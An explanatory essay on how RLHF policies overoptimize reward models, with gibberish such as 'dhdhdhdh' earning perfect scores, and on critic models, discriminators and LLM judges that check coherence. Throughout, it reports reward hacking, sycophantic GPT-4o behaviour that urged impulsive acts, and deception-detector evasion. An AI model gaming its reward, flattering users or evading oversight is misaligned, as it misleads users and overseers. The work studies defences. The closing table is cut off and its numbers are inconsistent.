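# Using a second model to catch incoherent outputs that a reward model rewards

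## How a reward model comes to prefer nonsense

A large language model first learns to write by predicting how a huge body of text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who read them. A program can check answers to arithmetic problems, but not a letter of condolence or a summary of a court ruling, and human graders are too slow to score the millions of answers a large training run uses. Developers therefore build a separate network that predicts which answers graders would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

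A reward model's predictions are imperfect, and training strongly optimizes for them. A model can end up producing answers that score very well but convey nothing to the reader, and in extreme cases are no longer language. "Incoherent output" covers any text that a careful reader cannot make sense of, from unreadable strings to fluent sentences that contradict each other. One proposed remedy is a second model that checks whether each answer makes sense. Whether it can help depends on why the nonsense scores highly.

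### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one according to those probabilities. The reward model scores that answer with a single number. It is usually also a language model, with an added output layer that returns a number instead of words.

Its training data are comparisons. A grader looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model's scores r(A) and r(B) have to predict the choice. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

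probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula gives a probability of one half that the grader prefers A when the scores are equal, and about 0.88 when A is ahead by two points. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score would change no predictions. A score therefore has no natural zero and no value that separates sense from nonsense. The grader also only has to decide which answer is better, not whether either one makes sense.

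*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes how the company produced such data at scale. DeepSeek had its earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. It averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths, to stop the reward model from treating length as a sign of quality. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

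Once the reward model is in place, training follows roughly the loop that Manning's *Reinforcement Learning* outlines. The current policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, a penalty limits how far the policy can drift from a frozen earlier copy, and an optimizer updates the policy. The updated policy then writes the next batch, and no one reads the answers unless they choose to check.

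The optimizer's job is to make high-scoring answers more probable. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their earlier DeepSeekMath work. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (sixteen in the DeepSeek-R1 runs), and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

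The update makes all of an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores above the group's mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage). Older methods instead compare the score with an estimate from an extra network, known as a critic in reinforcement learning. The critic in the proposed remedy is a different model, which judges whether an answer makes sense.

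Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 8, and the 8 is a false score given to a string of gibberish. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.35, so the formula gives advantages of −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. The update makes the gibberish more likely and all three sensible answers less likely. If the scores are instead 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, with the gibberish again on top, its advantage is +1.73, slightly more than before, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small lead. In a group of sixteen, one answer that leads fifteen equal ones by almost any margin has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Even a small error by the reward model can therefore strongly reinforce gibberish if it ranks the gibberish first.

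*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this bias. When nearly all answers to a prompt succeed, or nearly all fail, their scores have a low standard deviation, which yields larger advantages. *OR Else* (2026) shows the small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. GRPO also clips each update, which limits how much a single step can gain by shifting an answer's probability, but the shifts add up over many steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

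To measure how far the policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on RLHF, gives the practical recipe. Draw answers from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model (the frozen copy), and average the difference:

KL = average of [log p(answer under the policy) − log p(answer under the reference)]

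If the policy's typical answers are 100 times less likely under the reference model, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The drift penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Because a reference model seldom writes gibberish, the penalty is also a rough check that answers make sense, and Manning's *Regularization* presents it that way. However, Lambert lists 2026 training recipes that omit the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

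### Why high scores lead away from ordinary text

A reward model gives a score to any string, even one nobody has ever written, but its training comparisons constrain the score only for text similar to theirs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the training data. The reward model then scores length. The data doesn't support this rule for answers longer than those it contains, but the score keeps rising with every added paragraph while the answers get no better.

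Extra length leaves the text readable, but some other ways of raising the score do not. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF book, also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an accident of how the reward model was built makes those tokens raise the score. Lambert's *Lecture 9* shows one such output, which repeats the word "JavaScript" over and over.

Such flaws do harm mainly because the policy stops writing the sort of text that the reward model was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, attributes this to the training loop. The reward model scores answers from the current policy, and each update changes the policy and therefore the text to be scored next.

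These changes have a direction. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Among answers with score s, the average true quality is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real, and the other half comes from picking answers on which the reward model erred upward. Any procedure that selects for high scores selects for such errors too. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

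In this simple case, true quality keeps rising with more training, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues found, however, that true quality rises and then falls, which the formula cannot produce. They conclude that either the errors break the formula's assumptions or some other effect is at work, and they mainly suspect the reward model's failure outside its training data. As the policy moves into unfamiliar text, the score tracks quality less closely, and training for a higher score pushes the policy further into the text where the score tracks quality least.

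Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy still gets high scores on new prompts if the same reward model scores them, so testing on prompts kept out of training, the usual check for overfitting, won't expose the problem.

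Incoherent output is the form of overoptimization that readers can most easily recognize, but most overoptimized text is readable. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards, and the update had done well on the usual tests. Its answers were flattering and unwise but mostly coherent, so a check for coherence alone would have let most of them through.

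Unreadable text can also arise without any error in the score, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reward came from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. The rules neither favoured nor penalised mixing languages, but the model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance to make the text more readable.

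### The curves of 2022 and what came after

Practitioners had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but nobody had measured it carefully, because doing so requires a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a gold-standard reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against one of the small reward models, with the KL penalty switched off in nearly all runs, and recorded the scores from both the small model and the gold-standard model. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest.

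In both experiments the small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the initial policy's average score set to zero, the gold score R fits two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α stands for the initial gain from optimization, and β for the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the zero point, the policy is worse than it was before training, while the small reward model's score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very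 close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They fixed the form of the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score began to fall later and fell more gently. More comparisons also helped, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. In the runs that used a KL penalty, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve and reached no higher peak, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

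The design's weak point is its gold-standard judge, which is a reward model like the ones under test. If both the judge and the model under test give an answer a high score it doesn't deserve, that answer counts as a success. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially, so results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to human judgement. They also did not expect their formulas to apply to a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their own policies were too weak to do.

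An experiment at Anthropic from the same year, by Bai and colleagues, used real preference data. According to Lambert, the researchers split the data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with reinforcement learning against the first reward model and scored it with both. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. Because the second model was not used to train the policy, its scores revealed drift that the first model's scores could not.

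Later research mostly found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) examines overoptimization in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality also rises and then declines with these methods, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

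Aouad and colleagues filled a gap that the 2022 study had left open, the effect of the amount of data. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. Once K has outgrown the logarithm of M, moving the policy further from its starting point cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization.

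They then tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form remains uncertain for that model. With either curve, the returns from more data diminish severely. √log M grew by only about 40 percent as M grew five-hundredfold.

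Collecting more preference data is therefore an expensive fix. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They only selected or reweighted answers that an unmodified model had written, up to 8,192 per prompt. Their experiment can show how soon a reward model stops distinguishing good answers from mediocre ones, but not how a policy behaves once training has led it to produce text that the original model would never have written.

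When training R1, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models could exploit them in large-scale training. For general tasks, where it had no alternative, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. It warned that more steps might lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task well. Stopping early limits this problem but also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned.

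### A perfect score for "dhdhdhdh"

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described an extreme case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A policy was learning to solve math problems, and its answers were scored by an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade how well a student had done. Training went well for a while, but then the reward jumped to a perfect score, as if the policy had solved every problem.

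When the team read the solutions, they found that a typical one began with a line or two of ordinary arithmetic and then turned into the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh". The judge gave such solutions full marks. Karpathy's explanation is that nothing like the string had appeared in the judge's training, so its score was pure extrapolation, and reinforcement learning had found a place where the extrapolation went badly wrong. Gao and colleagues favour the same explanation for their falling curves. Patel suggested that the policy was in effect learning prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that another model will read. Karpathy thought that description too elaborate, because the string contained no instructions.

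He told the story from memory and did not name the models or the algorithm. He thought the example was probably public but cited no record of it. The suddenness is at least what one would expect from GRPO. No update can reinforce the string until a sampled answer contains it. Once one answer does and outscores the rest of its group, the update makes the string more probable, so more of the next answers contain it and the process repeats.

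Karpathy's rule of thumb from such experiences is that training against an LLM judge may work for ten or twenty steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand. DeepSeek's 400 steps suggest that the limit depends a good deal on the set-up, since the company combined its reward model with rule-based rewards. Karpathy also doubted that adding each discovered string to the judge's training data would solve the problem, since the new judge would have its own failures.

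*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) provides better evidence that the problem goes beyond one unlucky run. It reports that the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, gave two sets of gibberish mean scores of +33.64 and +43.78, compared with +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. Random strings averaged about −3.4, so the model overrates only particular kinds of nonsense.

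### The proposal

Anyone who looked at Karpathy's solutions would have seen at once that something was wrong. A reader can tell that a text is incoherent without knowing the right answer to the problem or judging which of two answers is better. The reward model's score combined correctness, helpfulness, style and accidents of the training data in one number, but left out coherence. A large enough error in any part of the score could outweigh the rest.

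Karpathy's case is also a reason not to expect too much of a second model. The scorer that approved "dhdhdhdh" was itself a language model, the kind of system one would use to detect gibberish. But it was prompted to judge how well the student had done, not whether the solution was readable, and the policy had trained against its scores throughout. A model given a narrower question might make fewer mistakes, and one whose scores the policy has not trained against might stay accurate for longer, but neither is certain.

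The proposal is to use a second model, the critic, only to classify whether each answer makes sense. The training procedure acts on that classification even when the reward model's score is high.

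## What kinds of model can check that an answer makes sense

An answer can go wrong in several ways, and the critics that researchers have built differ in which ones they detect. Suppose someone asks an assistant when the town library opens on Sunday, and the library's own page gives noon. The assistant might reply with:

- "dhdhdhdh", an unreadable string
- "It opens at noon on Sundays and stays closed all day on Sundays", fluent text that contradicts itself
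- a clear paragraph about the history of public libraries, which is off the question
- "It opens at nine", which is coherent and false

Skewed answers belong in the same category as the false ones. Each sentence of a skewed answer may be defensible, but the answer as a whole leans towards something the reward model overrates, such as flattery.

A reader who has only the answer can spot the unreadable string and the contradiction. The reader also needs the question to see that the history of libraries is irrelevant, and needs the library's page to see that nine is the wrong hour. Strictly speaking, only the string and the contradiction are incoherent, so a critic that accepts the other two replies may still be working correctly. But a reward model can overrate those replies just as easily.

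### The frozen starting model

Many RLHF runs already contain a crude critic, the frozen starting model behind the KL penalty. It reads the prompt and the answer and gives a probability for every token. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the aim of training as choosing the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. An answer adds a lot to the divergence if the policy writes it often and the starting model would almost never write it. Gibberish usually fits that description. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that score as high as possible on Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2-chat. That is about −10 for each of its 133 tokens, close to what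 random picks from the vocabulary would give. A policy that wrote this sequence one time in a hundred and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Unless β is below about 0.002, the penalty outweighs the gain.

A high enough score can still outweigh the penalty, however. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored 16 to 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on a leading reward model. If that gibberish were as improbable as the Starling sequence, a policy that wrote nothing else would incur a penalty of 1,340 × β. At β = 0.01, that is 13.4 points, which is less than the gibberish's lead over GPT-5's answers.

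A second weakness is that some nonsense is fairly probable under the starting model. One example is an answer that repeats a single word, like the "JavaScript" output in Lambert's lecture. After a text has repeated a word twenty times, a language model predicts that it will probably repeat it again. If each of the first twenty copies adds 5 to the penalty (before multiplying by β), and the starting model then gives every further copy a probability of 0.95, the next 200 copies add only about 10 in total. The penalty for the whole answer is about 110, compared with about 2,200 for 220 random tokens. These figures are made up, but the lower penalty for repetition follows from the way the penalty is summed token by token.

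The penalty for diverging from the starting model is even smaller for fluent nonsense. A contradiction may need only one mildly surprising word, and a word to which the starting model gives a one-in-twenty chance adds about 3 to the penalty. An off-topic answer is penalized mainly for its unexpected opening, because the rest reads as ordinary prose. If the starting model itself rambles incoherently in one answer out of a thousand, a policy that always rambles in exactly that way has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. False answers that the starting model already tends to give add nothing to the penalty. The penalty also rises when the policy learns to give good answers that the starting model seldom found, so neither a low nor a high penalty reliably shows whether an answer makes sense.

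Kwa and colleagues prove a more general limit. Like Gao and colleagues, they split the reward into true quality and error, but they ask how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

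The proof builds such a policy by having a tiny share of its answers earn huge rewards. Suppose the starting model has a 1/t² chance of a reward above t, so one answer in a million gets a reward above 1,000. A policy that raises that share to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 0.08. A policy that gets rewards above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015, and its other 99,999 answers are no better than before. When the errors alone produce the heavy tail, the average reward can grow without limit while true quality stays at the starting model's level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

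If the errors are light-tailed, though, a limit on the divergence also limits the reward. If quality and error are also independent and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty can reach any level of true quality when β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, and the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured are consistent with that.

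Which case applies to real reward models has to be tested. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with both a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, and scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. Both reward models are small by current standards, and the enormous scores that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 are a reason to repeat the test on newer ones, though a few extreme strings do not establish a heavy tail. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in training, and they note that a reward with an upper bound rules the problem out.

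### Classifiers trained on good and bad text

A discriminator is a classifier trained on good and bad texts to return the probability that a new text is good. The idea came to text generation from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell generated samples from real ones while a generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. *Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (2023) uses an extreme case to explain why this training is unstable. Once the generator reproduces the real data exactly, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and any further update based on its output moves the generator away from the optimum.

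A cooperative discriminator helps the generator choose its words. In an early example, *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (2018), Holtzman and colleagues combined several discriminators, each specialized in a different principle of good communication, to guide a generator towards more coherent passages. In *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022), the discriminator takes a context and a text and returns the probability that the text came from the training data rather than the generator. It trains on every opening fragment of each text, so it can score an unfinished sentence and steer the generator away from a bad continuation.

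The errors a discriminator catches depend on the two collections of text it learns from. It can recognize more unreadable strings or endless loops if the generator produced them while the discriminator was learning. Given the context as an input, it can also learn to recognize answers that don't address the question. But it estimates whether a text resembles human-written data, and people also contradict themselves and write false things, so it may miss these faults. It may also score sensible text in an unfamiliar style lower than familiar nonsense. A policy can also start producing a kind of nonsense that appears in neither collection, which is one reason to train the discriminator alongside the policy.

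Some classifiers use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an answer, instead of the text itself. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on activations from the middle layer of the starting model. The classifier estimates whether an answer is deceptive, so it looks for coherent falsehoods rather than gibberish. They set its threshold to catch 99 percent of deceptive answers and used its flags when labelling preference data. After training, 34 percent of the answers from a policy with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14 percent for one with 405 billion.

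As is common with classifiers, the detector was less reliable when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it screened. False alarms (good answers that the detector rejects) could then rise to levels that Hollinsworth and colleagues call impractical. A detector that rejects nearly everything has a high catch rate, but its rejections do little to distinguish bad answers from good ones.

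### A language model asked for a verdict

A developer can also write a prompt that describes a fault, usually with a few examples, and have a general-purpose language model check a text for it. The model outputs a word or a grade. This method needs no training data, and people tried using it to detect nonsense almost as soon as capable models became available.

In 2020 Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and found that it answered absurd questions without flagging them as nonsense. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI thought the prompt was to blame. He added an introduction with two examples and an instruction to answer normal questions but reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and GPT-3 began to flag absurd questions.

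*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger trial of the same idea. With a dozen or so examples in the prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people also overlook. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 36 sensible questions, mostly because it mistook unanswerable questions for nonsense. Five of the seven were about things nobody can know, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

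Other errors came from the examples. Both of the original examples that began with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" until the tester added two sensible questions that began the same way. Another nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 rejected all three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii that the tester tried. The trial was small and informal, it tested questions instead of answers, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3. But any judge that learns what nonsense is from a handful of examples can learn an incidental feature of those examples instead.

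The trial also shows that a verdict can be a probability instead of a yes or no. For "How many bonks are in a quoit?", GPT-3 gave the first word of its objection a probability of 36 percent and the start of a normal answer 17.5 percent. A developer can choose how probable an objection must be for the critic to reject an answer. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer false passes, which are bad answers that the critic accepts.

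By 2026 researchers were using such judges to label model output in bulk. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used 103 long transcripts of a coding model, in which the language model GLM-5 had marked the sentence-length segments that showed reward hacking. GLM-5 had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. If the two shares were equal, GLM-5 would miss about 22 percent of the hacks, and about 22 percent of its flags would be wrong. Some flagged segments only discussed a hack that the coding model then rejected, so Meek and colleagues ran a second round of judging before using the labels to train one of their methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise had GPT-4o count how many of a trained policy's answers were deceptive.

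In both studies, the judge looked for one specified kind of misbehaviour in readable text. Neither study measured how well a judge catches gibberish, which Karpathy's judge failed to catch. A judge that sees both the question and the answer has the information it needs to detect unreadable strings, contradictions and answers that don't address the question, but it still has to be asked to check for them.

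### Critics that write down their objections

People can check a model's reasons if it writes a critique that quotes the disputed part of the answer and explains what is wrong there, but not if it returns only a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to review code. Saunders and colleagues had trained models to write critiques in 2022, but the CriticGPT team used larger models and harder real-world material, and trained the critic with RLHF.

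Training a critic with RLHF requires people to judge which of several critiques is best, which is difficult if they have missed the error themselves. OpenAI therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and tried to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked three machine-written critiques together with their own description, and OpenAI used these rankings as the preference data for ordinary RLHF.

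When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques of each answer and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages quoted

Raising m produces longer critiques, which find more of the real bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the project, and they do not know which setting would be best for training a policy.

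CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs in code than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. A rough extrapolation suggested that a model trained the way ChatGPT ordinarily is would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at this task. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. This second test is closer to real use, but its bugs were easier to find, since a person had already caught each one.

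CriticGPT also invents bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers. People who edited its critiques invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people who reviewed without it. CriticGPT was also tested on ordinary ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique beside them. In 24 percent of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The critiques therefore helped contractors find serious problems, but about three out of four complaints did not turn out to be serious, and a person has to sort these out because an automatic rejection rule can't.

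Finding a flaw and classifying an answer as flawed turned out to be partly separate skills. McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators that returned only the probability that a piece of code was good. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. This shows that the two overlook different bugs, but not that critics are better overall, because the researchers picked those cases for the discriminator's failures. On hard competition problems, the critics' critiques did not significantly help people tell a correct program from an incorrect one.

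All of this concerns code, where a bug is fairly easy to define. Planting errors should also work for incoherence, since an editor can insert a contradiction into a good answer and know exactly what the critic should find. But a critic trained on planted contradictions might not recognize the ones a policy produces. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural errors among the main weaknesses of their study.

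CriticGPT wrote critiques for people to read. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which uses its own critiques to score answers. It reads the prompt and an answer, writes a critique, and then predicts a reward from all three. It can also write several critiques and average the resulting rewards.

The training data come from the language model itself. For each pair of answers that people have compared, the model writes several critiques of both answers, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average grade. The model then summarizes or ranks the critiques to improve their quality. Training minimizes

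λ × (loss for writing critiques) + (1 − λ) × (loss for predicting preferences)

with λ equal to 1 until the last pass through the data and falling steadily during that pass. The model thus learns to write critiques before it learns to score, and it has less time to overfit the preferences. Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM predicted preferences 3.7 to 7.3 percent more accurately than standard reward models and LLM judges.

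A model can get better at predicting preferences without becoming an independent check on whether an answer makes sense. If graders preferred a smooth answer that contradicts itself, and the critiques marked it down for the contradiction, Yu and colleagues' filter would discard that pair. The system would then have fewer examples of the objection that a critic checking for sense should raise.

### What the critic receives

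Even a better critic cannot find an error if its input lacks the evidence for it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a set of answers whose errors people had marked. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. An LLM judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

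Three researchers at the company Hosho compared judges with and without the source material on a larger scale. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Paying for a stronger model made almost no difference in either condition.

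As a control, Kumar and colleagues added a detector for contradictions between an answer's statements to a judge that had no access to the source. False complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors the judge found also fell, from 65 to 30 percent. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so checking for self-consistency could not reveal them. A critic can therefore be good at recognizing incoherence and still miss most factual errors.

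Giving a critic more material can make it less accurate. On news summaries, the original article raised a critic's balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article lowered it to 0.618, because the critic began to reject accurate sentences that the reference did not include. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. The wrong source document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Relevance mattered more than quantity, since with only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the critic still found 98 percent of the errors it found with all of it.

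A critic needs the question to notice when an answer doesn't address it, but seeing the question may also make the critic reject correct answers. In one test, a judge given the question but no source rejected 54 percent of correct answers, compared with 20 percent when it was given only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the right answer and reject others. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the cause is not certain. A developer could avoid the problem by asking for two separate verdicts, one on whether the text is readable and consistent, given without seeing the question, and another on whether the text addresses the question.

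Unfounded complaints make answers worse when a system acts on them. In an instruction-following test, a language model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84 to 70 percent. A request to revise without feedback raised the share to 87 percent, and an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90 percent.

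The study comes from a company, and outsiders have had little time to check it. The researchers wrote down their predictions before most of the runs, but in a private repository that readers cannot verify, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set. Some of the results on marked errors also depend on a language model to decide whether a complaint matches an error. The comparison on 1,100 claims uses existing human labels instead, and it is the strongest evidence that access to the source matters more than the choice of judge.

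### Reward faults that leave the text coherent

Giving the checking model the source document helps it catch false answers. Skewed answers are harder to catch because there may be no document that they contradict. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A reply that encourages someone to quit a job in a rage can still be grammatical, consistent and relevant to the question.

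The reward for users' thumbs-up clicks was one of several changes in the update. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. None of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and it has since begun to add some that do. A critic model would also have needed an explicit instruction to look for flattery.

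A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a sillier case with a similar cause, in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

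The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, ended up in the training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did.

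One goblin in a metaphor is harmless, and a critic would be right to accept the answer that contains it. The problem is how often the word appears across answers, which a single answer can't show. The KL penalty does depend on this frequency, but it is very small for a quirk of this size. If the starting model used the word in one answer out of a thousand and the policy used it in one out of ten, and nothing else changed, the divergence would be only about 0.37 nats. OpenAI found the cause by comparing many training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, which a critic that reads one answer at a time cannot do.

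## How the critic's verdict enters training

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the critic gives it a score c, which ranges from 0 for nonsense to 1 for an answer that clearly makes sense. Training requires a single number for each answer, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the two scores. Different rules can reinforce different answers given the same r and c scores.

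Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt. The last column gives the advantages that GRPO computes if it ignores the critic.

| Answer | r | c | Advantage from r alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 2 | 0.9 | −0.73 |
| B, fair | 1 | 0.9 | −1.21 |
| C, gibberish | 6 | 0.1 | +1.21 |
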